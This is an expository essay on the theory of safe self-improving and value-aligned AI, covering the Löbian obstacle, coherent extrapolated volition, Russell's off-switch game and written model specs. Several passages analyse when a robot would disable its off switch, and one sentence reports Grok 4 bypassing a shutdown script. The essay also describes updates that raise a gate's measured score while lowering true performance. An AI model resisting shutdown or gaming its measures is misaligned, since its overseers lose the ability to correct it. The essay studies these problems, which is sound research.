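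To approve the successor, the parent needs the premise for every action *b* that the successor might take. By Löb's theorem, *T* would then have to prove that every such action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst option available. That is normally false, so a theory that proves only truths will not prove it. The parent therefore cannot approve the successor by this argument, even if it is an exact copy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

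In this model, an agent that leaves its code alone is also choosing a successor, which is the same agent one step later. In the essay *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks why an agent that cannot trust its own reasoning should "even believe that its own continued existence is valuable".

Fallenstein and Soares showed that the Gödel machine has the same difficulty and a second one. Its target theorem states that a change is better than keeping the present code. If the machine's axioms were inconsistent, the present code might later accept a faulty proof that happened to recommend the best possible action. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent, so it cannot rule this out and therefore cannot prove that any change is strictly better than no change.

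The obstacle arises when a successor will find its own proofs and act on them. A machine can still prove, for example, that a new sorting routine returns the same lists as the old one.

### The button that nobody presses

Programmers could try adding the missing premise to *T* as an axiom. Logicians know how to write a theory that refers to itself in this way, but Gödel's result implies that the resulting theory is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrated the problem with what Yudkowsky had called the procrastination paradox.

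An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or leave it and carry on with the same code. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed anyway. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that waiting is acceptable. Every later version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

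An agent that uses only the standard axioms of set theory cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button. Because the obstacle prevents the paradox here, any way around it must prevent the paradox by other means.

### Trust that runs out

The simplest repair is to give each agent a stronger theory than its successor's. Let *T*₀ be standard set theory. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and let *T*₂ be *T*₁ plus axioms stating the same about *T*₁.

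| Agent | Its theory | Successor it can approve |
|---|---|---|
| First | *T*₂ | One that uses *T*₁ |
| Second | *T*₁ | One that uses *T*₀ |
| Third | *T*₀ | None |

The first two agents can complete the fourth step of the argument because their axioms supply the premise. The third has no such axiom. Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays this failure. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, an agent that begins with *T*₇ can rewrite itself seven times. For the million changes that Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined, the designers would need *T*₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ and would have to fix that number in advance. Each successor can also prove less than its parent, although the machine is supposed to be improving itself. For example, *T*₁ proves that set theory is consistent, but *T*₀ does not.

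### Approving successors without end

In 2013, Fallenstein found a more promising sequence, an infinite series of theories that prove only truths, each of which proves that the next can be trusted on certain statements. The numbering now goes up, so an agent can approve rewrites indefinitely. The statements must have the form "for every time *t*, such-and-such is true of the first *t* steps", where a computer could check each case. This form allows "Up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world" but excludes "Somebody will eventually press the button", and that exclusion avoids the procrastination paradox.

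A second way around the problem, called parametric polymorphism, lets every agent keep the same theory. The theory contains a symbol κ that stands for an unspecified whole number. In a simple version, an agent acts only if it can prove that the action is safe for the next κ steps. An extra axiom states that if κ is greater than zero, anything the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

If the successor proves that its action is safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that the action is safe for κ − 1 steps. Building the successor takes one more step, which brings the total to κ and meets the parent's own condition. The successor can use the same argument about its own successor. Löb's theorem does not block this reasoning because the parent always draws a slightly weaker conclusion than the one the successor proved.

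Someone reasoning from outside the theory can show by induction that the agents are safe for any number of steps. If κ is 0, the new axiom holds trivially, so the theory's theorems are true. If the theorems are true for one value of κ, the axiom is true for the next value, and so are the theorems. But the agent cannot reproduce this reasoning, or even prove that κ is greater than zero. The method also works only for goals that people can divide into steps.

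### Weaver's criticism

Nik Weaver, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, attended a MIRI workshop on these problems. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), he called the constructions in the 2013 draft clever but thought they had "a nonstandard flavor". He suspected that this was unavoidable unless researchers changed the problem.

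He attributed part of the problem to the rule about when a machine may act. Suppose a machine may take some action once it has proved *A*, and an assistant that uses the same theory reports a proof of *A*. The machine can establish that *A* has a proof, but it cannot conclude from this that *A* is true. It has to check the whole proof line by line before acting, although the result is already known. Its programmers could also let it act once it has proved "*A* has a proof". That helps, but the new rule does not cover the case where the machine proves "either *A* is true or *A* has a proof" without proving either half.

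Weaver's remedy was to add the term "assertible", which roughly means that a statement has a perfect rational justification. The machine may act on anything it can show to be assertible. His rules for the term leave out the step from "*A* is assertible" to "*A* is true", because including it would lead to contradictions. He proved that if the original axioms are true, the machine will never show a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible.

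Delegating action is harder than using an assistant, because the parent must endorse in advance every judgement that the successor might make. Weaver suggested avoiding this problem by letting the new system think but not act. In a machine that modifies itself, this could mean making some parts of the code off limits. A small verifier could then stay unchanged and check the improved parts' proofs. This is probably the most practical of the proposals, but the machine could never improve the protected parts, and some proofs might be too long for the old verifier to check. For a successor that must act on its own, Weaver offered a solution that also relies on numbers without definite values.

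### Probabilities in place of proofs

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász took a different approach in 2013. Their system assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities. For any fractions *a* and *b*, it satisfies

if *a* < P(*S*) < *b*, then P(*a* < P(*S*) < *b*) = 1.

The system is certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but never exactly, and this imprecision prevents a paradox. For example, a sentence might state that its own probability is less than 1. If the system had exact access to its probabilities, any probability it gave this sentence would lead to a contradiction. Without exact access, it can give the sentence a probability of 1, because it can never rule out that the true figure is very slightly lower.

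The four researchers proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists. In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky cautioned that the Löbian obstacle would remain unresolved until someone found a version that a computer could run and showed how a self-modifying agent would use it. In 2014 Fallenstein found that the procrastination paradox arises in this system in almost the same form as in systems based on proof.

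Logical inductors, the reasoners that no trader can exploit, do have an algorithm, and they learn to trust their later selves. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that, roughly,

P(*S* now, given that P(*S* later) > *p*) ≥ *p*.

For example, the reasoner considers *S* at least about 80% likely on the assumption that it will one day consider *S* more than 80% likely. Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because the reasoner treats its later opinion as strong evidence, not as a guarantee of truth.

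This is the most natural form of self-trust among the proposals, and it is close to how people trust their own judgement. But the result holds only in the long run, and only for the beliefs of later stages of the same reasoner. It does not cover decisions or a successor with a new design. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, add that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything", which makes them a poor basis for choosing a successor.

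### Does the obstacle matter for systems that learn?

Today's AI systems do not decide by proof, an objection that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard raised in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He observed that the field's recent successes came from moving away from logic and towards statistical learning. Soares and Fallenstein agreed that practical agents would have to reason under uncertainty, but replied that many of the same obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

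This reply is partly right. Stuart Armstrong had pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so the strict form of the obstacle is specific to formal logic. The procrastination paradox is more general, because it requires only that the agent with the button have enough trust in its successor's reasoning, whatever that trust is based on.

Löb's theorem also causes problems for the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists, philosophers and computer scientists use to model rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once they include self-referential sentences. Suppose an agent knows, for each statement, that the statement is true if the agent knows it. Löb's theorem then implies that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The paper proposes two logics that avoid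 this.

The obstacle would not stop a large trained model from approving a successor, because such a model can do so without a proof. It is more likely to err by approving one on weak evidence. Research on the obstacle is relevant to such a model mainly if someone wants its approval to guarantee that the successor is safe.

Christiano, who had helped find the probabilistic principle, came to doubt that the problem deserved special attention. In his essay he imagines an AI that shares people's values and estimates any quantity as well as they do, including how much good a proposed successor would do. That estimate would not be predictably too high or too low, so the AI could use it to judge the successor without any special theory of self-trust. People have no axiom that their own beliefs are true. They trust their judgement as far as experience supports it, much as they trust a wise colleague.

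Christiano also thought that proponents exaggerated the number of changes involved. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's efficiency more than 13 times, and by then the new system's abilities have made most of the earlier safety work obsolete. If each change carries a one in 1,000 risk of disaster, the total risk is about 1% for ten changes, whereas a million changes would almost certainly end in disaster. Earlier versions could also monitor their successors, and he thought an ordinary bug was unlikely to alter a system's aims while leaving its behaviour almost exactly as intended.

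These are good reasons to think the obstacle will not decide whether self-improvement goes well. But he assumes an AI that already has the right values and sound judgement, which is most of what friendly AI researchers wanted to secure. Sound judgement about a successor smarter than any earlier system is especially hard to establish, because the AI's record consists of judgements about weaker systems. His point about bugs is also weaker for trained models than for written programs, because training can change a model's aims without anyone editing a line of code that states them.

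### Recent results

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport asked when an agent that maximises expected utility would want to keep its own way of deciding. Agents that use ordinary decision theories sometimes would not. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a commitment to pay has an expected value of ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45. Once the coin has landed heads, paying would only lose the agent $10, so an ordinary agent refuses. An ordinary agent that expected this offer before the toss would therefore rewrite itself into one that pays.

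Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Demski and colleagues proved that if such an agent chooses its entire policy at once, it never strictly prefers to modify itself, as long as outcomes depend only on its behaviour and not on how its code works. They found this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance makes no later decisions that it would need to trust.

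In the main result by Demski and colleagues, the agent makes each decision when it arises. It knows that its later choices will follow the same rule, but not what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires. The agent still never strictly prefers to modify itself, but this holds only under strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also value its unknown later choice at least as highly as if it already knew the choice. Demski and colleagues compared this last assumption to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before finding it. They called their results sketches. The theorems show that an agent may be content to stay as it is, which is an easier problem than judging whether a smarter successor would be an improvement.

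In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) studied automated gates that decide whether a system may adopt a proposed update. They proved that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and nothing else. As in Turing's argument about the halting problem, an update can run the gate on itself and then do the opposite of what the gate predicts. Letting the gate make random choices does not help, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time. Nor does requiring it only to pick one improvement from a list, rather than judge every candidate.

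Like Rice's theorem, this result does not rule out a gate that rejects some good updates. The second half of the paper is more troubling. A gate that tests each update for a limited time and considers a limited number of proposals can reliably find updates that raise the score it measures. But Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which every step raises the measured score and lowers the true one. Suppose a gate scores only the first hour of a system's work, and each update gains one point in that hour but loses two points later. After ten updates, the measured score is ten points higher and the true score is ten points lower.

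## Can human values be specified for a machine?

Nobody has yet written a specification of human values that a powerful machine could safely follow exactly. This limits any proof of safety, because a guarantee that a machine pursues its goal is only as good as the goal. The gate in Moser and colleagues' example works exactly as its designers specified, but every update it approves makes the system worse. Proponents of friendly AI soon gave up on writing the values down and looked instead for a procedure that would find them. Others proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want. AI companies have since trained language models that answer many moral questions about as sensibly as an ordinary person, which has reopened the debate over how hard the problem was in the first place.

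### Why a short list of values fails

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people value for their own sake, among them life, health, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom and adventure. *Complexity of value*, an online reference article, argues that nobody could fit this list into one page of computer code. Many of the items have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from worthless ones. For instance, the number of grains of sand on a beach counts as knowledge, but few people would want a universe full of such facts. The article admits that nobody can settle the matter without a theory of what makes values correct.

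Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, used a sum to explain what goes wrong when designers leave things out. Suppose that what people care about is

*U*(*x*) = *U*₁(*x*) + *U*₂(*x*) + … + *U*₂₄₅(*x*),

with a term for each of the many drives in human psychology, and that the designers give a machine only the first ten. If a plan raises those ten by one point in total and lowers the rest by a thousand, the machine counts it as an improvement. It might protect people from harm by taking away their liberty. Yudkowsky added that human psychology does not really run on a utility function, so the formula is already a simplification.

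In two of Eliezer Yudkowsky's examples, the AI's goal has a single term. An AI that earns a reward when satisfied users press a button might fill the solar system with hardware for storing ever larger totals. An AI trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiling faces. Bill Hibbard, who had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness, thought an intelligent machine would not make such a stupid mistake. He also wanted to use people's agreement to correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that tiny loudspeakers repeating words of approval would satisfy a goal of winning agreement just as well. A machine may be able to tell a loudspeaker from a person, but this affects its choices only if its goal depends on the difference.

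An essay in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) adds that such a system would do well in early tests. While it was weak, it would make real people smile, and its designers would think that the method worked. The failure would appear only once the system could build smiling faces out of molecules.

Moral philosophy offers more careful candidates than smiles. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, imagined handing some of them to a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and carries out its instructions literally:

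| Instruction | What the genie might do |
|---|---|
| Maximise pleasure | Fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience it can have |
| Minimise human suffering | Kill everyone painlessly |
| Satisfy human desires | Rewire people so that they want only to lie quietly on the ground |

The third result is likely because people's desires are inconsistent and conflict with other people's, so changing the desires may be easier than satisfying them.

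These are thought experiments, and a committed hedonist could accept the first outcome, but they make it plausible that every simple theory, taken to its limit, leads to an outcome most people would hate. However, they assume that the genie interprets its instructions literally, which is reasonable for a goal written in code but less so for a model trained on human language.

### The morals of 1800

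It would be a mistake to make even a complete list of present values permanent. Yudkowsky and colleagues imagined an AI that was still fighting for slavery because its makers had given it the explicit morals of 1800. That AI would be following its specification perfectly. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) makes the same argument about the ancient Greeks.

Letting an AI's values drift would not solve the problem, because most random changes would make them worse. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested programming an AI to do what people would have told it to do if they had its knowledge and its ability to consider many moral arguments, reflect on themselves and modify themselves. They compared this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two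 agree.

The argument assumes that the changes since 1800 have been progress, and people in any period tend to think this of changes that led to their own views. But a weaker assumption is enough, because anyone who suspects that some of their moral beliefs are mistaken has a reason not to fix all of them forever.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay is the most detailed version of this idea. Its main character, Fred, wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A. His "volition", as Yudkowsky uses the word, is box B, because that is what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Extrapolating people's volition means working out what they would want if they

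- knew more;
- thought faster, and so found plans and arguments that they now miss;
- were more the people they wished they were;
- had grown up farther together, so that the prediction includes what they would learn from one another.

The third condition covers wishes that people themselves reject. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. Helping Fred then does not include killing Steve.

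Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should start from the extrapolated volition of all humanity, as far as it is coherent. Coherence requires strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, without strong opposition. Unlike in a majority vote, a firm and consistent wish of 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused preference of 60%. Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody today could understand, the machine should not fill people's lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

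The machine should leave options open where humanity has not yet decided. If the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable or contradictory, a young friendly AI "does not guess". It leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down in a controlled way.

Yudkowsky revised part of this within days. He decided the rules about agreement might make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. The initial procedure was only supposed to determine what people would want to run instead, which might be a different AI, a legislature or something nobody had thought of. He hoped the programmers would not need to be wise, because the procedure could correct their mistakes.

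All this describes a goal but gives no algorithm for achieving it. In the essay, the machine takes what it knows about Fred's mind, does "something complicated", and produces his volition. Yudkowsky called his wording poetic and his measures of confusion and unpredictability ad hoc. The essay contains no definition precise enough to use in a proof.

The result would also be difficult to check. Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But many Americans of 1800, shown the year 2000, would have been horrified by interracial marriage, and some might have doubted whether slavery should end if this was where it led. A present-day judge might also be horrified by a good future, so horror would not be a reliable sign that the procedure had failed.

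The starting point may also influence the answer. Yudkowsky accepted that different reasonable initial definitions of volition might lead to different final ones, and he did not mind as long as the result was a good place to live. This weakens the claim that the method leaves the decision to humanity, because the programmers who choose the initial definition may be choosing the answer. They also have to decide whose wishes count in the first round.

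### Can a machine be ethical before people agree on ethics?

Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, the editors of The New Atlantis, argue in the journal's article *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can guarantee ethical behaviour in robots unless we know which ethical system is best and have some consensus on it. Programmers would first have to solve all of ethics, and probably the rest of philosophy as well.

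One example is a robot babysitter looking after a child who asks for ice cream. Too much fat and sugar is bad for children, but so is too little fat. The child may not have eaten dinner, or may be terribly sad. To be certain of doing what is best, the robot would have to settle open questions in medicine, child psychology and the law. Deciding whether to let the child climb a tree is harder still, because taking physical risks may be vital to a child's development.

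In another example, an armed robot sees a man about to shoot someone and can stop him only by shooting him. Any choice may lead to a death, and the right one could depend on whether the gunman is a police officer or whether his target is about to attack other people. Keiper and Schulman conclude that calculating the best outcome requires great predictive ability and "certainty and consensus on how one values the different outcomes". In their view, people will never stop arguing about how to value outcomes, because dilemmas are a permanent part of moral life. They add that a machine with no longings of its own could not comprehend human ones.

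Their examples test an early definition of friendliness, under which a machine does what people ask without causing involuntary pain, death or bodily change. They are right that this closely resembles Asimov's laws. Coherent extrapolated volition does not require people to agree beforehand, because it relies on agreement they would reach later. But nobody knows how much they would agree, and if they kept disagreeing however much they learned, the machine would find too little agreement to do much.

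A second reply is that parents already hire babysitters who cannot settle questions in nutrition or moral philosophy. They want someone who avoids serious mistakes and calls when in doubt. The objection is therefore strong against a guarantee of perfectly ethical behaviour, which Muehlhauser had also ruled out, but much weaker against the hope for a reliably decent machine. A machine may also be able to predict people's longings without sharing them, as a doctor who has never smoked can predict a smoker's cravings.

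### Judging by what people would have valued

Muehlhauser and Bostrom suggested giving machines an algorithm for working out what people would value if they knew more, were wiser and were more the people they wished to be. Such a machine has to evaluate statements such as "if people were like *A*, they would value *V*". In their reply, *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, Boyles and Joaquin (2020) saw three problems with this. There are infinitely many conditions *A* to program, since people could know more about any combination of subjects. *V* is hard to specify, because it has to be more ideal than the values people hold now. *A* and *V* also seem disconnected, because knowing more does not by itself give anyone better values.

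The problem with *A* is less serious than it looks. One formula can predict the path of a ball for infinitely many throws, and a good model of human thinking would not need a separate entry for each condition either. Designers would still have to decide which conditions matter. A procedure can define *V* before anyone knows the answer, just as Shannon's tree of moves defines the best move in a chess position that nobody has analysed.

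The gap between *A* and *V* is harder to close. A swindler who learned more psychology might only become a better swindler. Yudkowsky's third condition adds people's wish to be better, but this helps only with people who have that wish. Proponents can reply that they are trying to find what people would want, not what is morally right. This reply is consistent, but it won't reassure anyone who believes a wiser humanity could still want something terrible.

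### Russell's uncertain machine

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed that a machine should start work without knowing what people want and find out as it goes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) restates the three principles that he set out in his book *Human Compatible*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
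2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour.

Russell and three colleagues had already shown, in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), how the second principle could give a machine a reason to accept being switched off. An ordinary utility function gives it no such reason. The paper describes a robot that can act immediately without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose its action and let a person decide whether to switch it off.

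Suppose the robot thinks there is a probability of 0.6 that an action is worth +10 to the person and a probability of 0.4 that it is worth −20. The person knows which it is. The robot's options have these expected values:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- letting the person decide: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the person will use it only when the action is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that if the person always chooses correctly, letting them decide is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The person's choice gives the robot free and reliable information, which can improve a decision but never makes it worse on average.

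People make mistakes, however. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever way the facts lie, letting them decide is worth

0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−20) = 6 − 14*e*.

This falls to zero when *e* is 3/7, or about 43%. If the person errs more often than that, the robot should switch itself off. A more confident robot has much less patience with human error:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of letting the person decide | Letting the person decide is strictly best if |
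|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14*e* | *e* is below 43% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5*e* | *e* is below about 9.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | Never |

In the last two rows, a robot that stops deferring will bypass the person and act. This is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. But a robot that is wrongly certain of its goal will also bypass a competent adult.

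They also derived a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value of its action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Its incentive to let the person decide is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(*C*),

where π is the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ is how fast that probability rises with the action's true value, and P(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive. Greater uncertainty and better human judgement increase the first term, while the second grows with the robot's confidence that it already knows best.

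Designers cannot just make σ² very large, because a robot much less certain than its evidence warrants will be of little use. This loss of usefulness grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the comparison to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if people are only partly rational, a robot must have some uncertainty or it will disable the switch. The second row of the table shows that some uncertainty may not be enough to prevent this.

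Unequal information causes a problem even when people reason perfectly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything relevant. If the robot has seen evidence the person hasn't seen, it may expect even a perfectly rational person to stop a useful action, and so disable the switch. The robot can always defer if a perfectly rational person has all the information, but few people dealing with a more knowledgeable machine would.

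Another limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If it had other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. MIRI's researchers call a related difficulty the problem of fully updated deference. Once a machine has learned all it can about people's preferences, it gains nothing more by asking, but it may still be wrong.

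The machine could be wrong about what people want because behaviour does not reveal preferences on its own. Fred may ask for box A because he wants that box, or because he mistakenly believes it contains the diamond. To tell these apart, the machine needs a theory of how people go wrong, and a mistake in that theory can persist however much the machine observes. Russell's approach therefore gives a machine good reasons to ask while it is learning, but someone must still define what it should learn.

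### Do language models already understand what people value?

Proponents had long expected machines to learn values instead of having programmers write them down. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests*, a guide to the institute's research, called learning from training data more promising than hand-coding everything people care about. But it warned that researchers knew little about how to recognise unrepresentative data, or how to make sure a machine adopts the values it learns about.

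GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, made learning human values look much easier. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023), a LessWrong essay, argued that MIRI's researchers should admit that part of the problem had turned out easier than they had said. Barnett distinguished between understanding human values, stating them in a form that others can use, and caring about them. A machine that understands values might still lie about them or stay silent, but GPT-4 gives reasonable answers when asked whether an outcome is good. Barnett expected that people could soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function", with judgement about as good as an ordinary person's.

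Barnett quoted older MIRI writing to show that its researchers had expected specifying human values to be difficult. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone asks a genie to get their mother out of a burning building, and the genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom, which floods a room when told to fill a cauldron, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks.

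In Barnett's summary, MIRI answered that understanding values had never been the hard part, and that a superintelligence would know what people want but might not care. Soares had written that most of the problem is getting a powerful machine to pursue any chosen goal, rather than choosing the goal. He also recalled predicting, around 2021, that ethical questions would be no harder for language models than other questions. Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language so early.

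Some of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. If it means the answers people give when asked about their values, language models already reproduce these well. If it means what people would conclude after the long reflection that Yudkowsky described, nobody knows those conclusions, so nobody can check a model's answers against them.

Barnett is right about the everyday cases. The literal-minded genie is no longer a good guide to how an AI will interpret a request, although the old examples suggested that interpretation would be a serious obstacle. But he acknowledged that his argument does not address whether a machine will care about what people want. A model that judges ordinary outcomes well may also misjudge strange ones. If designers used the model's ratings as a specification, a proof could show only that the machine's actions earn high ratings. A powerful machine searching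 hard for high ratings might find outcomes that the model misjudges, much as the evolved circuits earned points by using radio waves.

### Values in writing

AI companies now describe the values they want their models to have in ordinary prose. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, gives OpenAI's rules priority over those of a business using the model, which in turn take priority over the user's. Anthropic's new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, contains a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons, but mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. Anthropic also asks the model to put human oversight ahead of its broader ethical views for now, because training may have given it flawed values that it is unaware of. This is close to Russell's second principle, although Anthropic asks for deference in words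 rather than deriving it from a calculation.

Such documents can cover far more of what people value than a short list could. But they cannot serve as the specification a proof requires, because their terms have no exact definitions and reasonable readers can disagree about what they imply.

Models also follow written principles imperfectly. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements about how they should behave, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. It used the developers' own models as judges, so the figure depends on how well those models interpret the rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight et al., 2025) gave 12 leading models requests that force a choice between two legitimate values, and found more than 70,000 cases in which their responses differed substantially.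 Large differences were often a sign that the written principles contradicted each other or were open to several readings.

Better wording would fix some of these failures but probably not all. In Schlatter and colleagues' shutdown experiments, for example, Grok 4 usually bypassed the script even when told explicitly to allow the shutdown.

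## Was new theory the right research to do first?

From 2013, MIRI put most of its effort into the mathematics of ideal agents. Few other people worked on the safety of advanced AI at the time, so even correct theorems could be a poor use of researchers' time. MIRI's critics mostly accepted that the danger was real, but they doubted that anyone could work out a theory of safe AI without an advanced AI to study, or that the theory would fit the machines engineers eventually built. They were right that those machines would come out of machine learning. It is less clear that the theory was unnecessary, because nobody has shown that other methods are enough to make advanced AI safe.

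### A bet without an experiment

Holden Karnofsky co-directed GiveWell, which advises donors on charities. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He imagined that the institute had a formal argument that its machine's utility function was friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched the machine on. The designers might have misstated the goal, or correctly stated a goal with catastrophic consequences nobody had foreseen. Even if the goal was fine, the machine's picture of the world might be wrong, and the error might not show until the machine had changed its surroundings.

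Karnofsky argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and that this one was "the world's largest bet on a highly complex theory", with no experiment beforehand.

Proponents never meant to skip experiments. Soares later said he did not expect the code of an advanced AI to be bug-free, or literally proven safe, before anyone ran it. If a careful team's design had a serious flaw, he thought, the system would most likely just not work, or would misbehave so obviously that nobody would release it. The team might then be unable to fix the problem in any reasonable time. This answers the charge of recklessness, but it also somewhat weakens the case for doing theory first, because if serious flaws are usually easy to notice, people can learn a good deal by trial and error.

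Karnofsky also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Programmers judged Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, by whether it gave the answers a well-informed person would give, so making a system intelligent and making it do what people want might be a single task. This was a good guess about language models, because developers improve them largely by training them to give answers people approve of. But the two tasks are different when a model learns to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

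### Tools and agents

Karnofsky proposed building AI as a tool instead of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. A tool and an agent may both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. The tool then shows people the action and the reasons for it, while the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution. What Google Maps displays isn't chosen to maximise anything, so misleading the driver would serve no goal. A very capable tool could also help people work out a theory of friendliness and test a utility function before giving it to an agent.

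Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft, conceded that the institute had not answered this argument in clear writing. Yudkowsky replied that "just show people the plan" was simple to say in English, but programmers would have to define mathematically what counts as a good explanation. If they rewarded a machine for cheap solutions and accurate predictions, and a patient asked for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, the machine might answer that he would soon die whatever he did. The patient would then despair and kill himself, which would make the prediction accurate and end the disease at no cost.

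This example assumes that the machine picks its answers for their effect on the reader, which Karnofsky had ruled out. Yudkowsky's next point does not depend on that assumption. If a machine offers a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people may be unable to check the prediction, so they would be carrying out the plan on faith. He also observed that most software does not ask permission. A car's stability control acts without consulting the driver, and trading programs buy and sell within microseconds, because the drawbacks of asking a person would outweigh the benefits.

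That last observation has held up best. A language model that answers questions is close to Karnofsky's tool. Developers turned such models into agents by adding software that carries out the model's output, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. So Karnofsky was right that the calculation and the action can be separated, but wrong to expect that people would usually keep them separate. If an agent takes 1,000 steps to finish a job that would take a skilled person a day, and someone spends 30 seconds approving each step, the approvals take more than eight hours and the agent saves almost no time.

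Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He answered that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of friendliness, and that the remedy was security. This answer was too quick, because the companies that now sell agents also fund research on making them safe and could use a theory that worked. Still, several years of using models mostly as tools gave researchers much of the feedback he had asked for.

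### MIRI's reasons for starting with theory

*MIRI's Approach* (MIRI, 2015), an essay by Soares, explained that MIRI looked for problems people could not solve even if the task were far easier. MIRI asked whether someone could write a program that would succeed on a computer of unlimited size. Someone could write one that holds a conversation, provided that an indestructible box asks the questions and marks the answers. The program could test every possible hypothesis about the box and give the replies that the surviving hypotheses predict will score best. Nobody could write one that makes as much diamond as possible, because nobody knows how to make a program find the diamond in its own model of the world. MIRI chose problems that nobody knew how to solve even in principle, whereas most AI researchers work on doing in practice what people can already do in principle.

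Nate Soares used historical examples to argue that developing theory first can work. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed the theory of computation before computers existed. For centuries, mathematicians who tried to make sense of uncertainty reasoned themselves into paradoxes, until Andrey Kolmogorov put probability on firm foundations. Without probability theory, Soares argued, AI researchers could still have built neural networks, but they would have lacked ways to find what a system cannot learn or to set limits on its errors.

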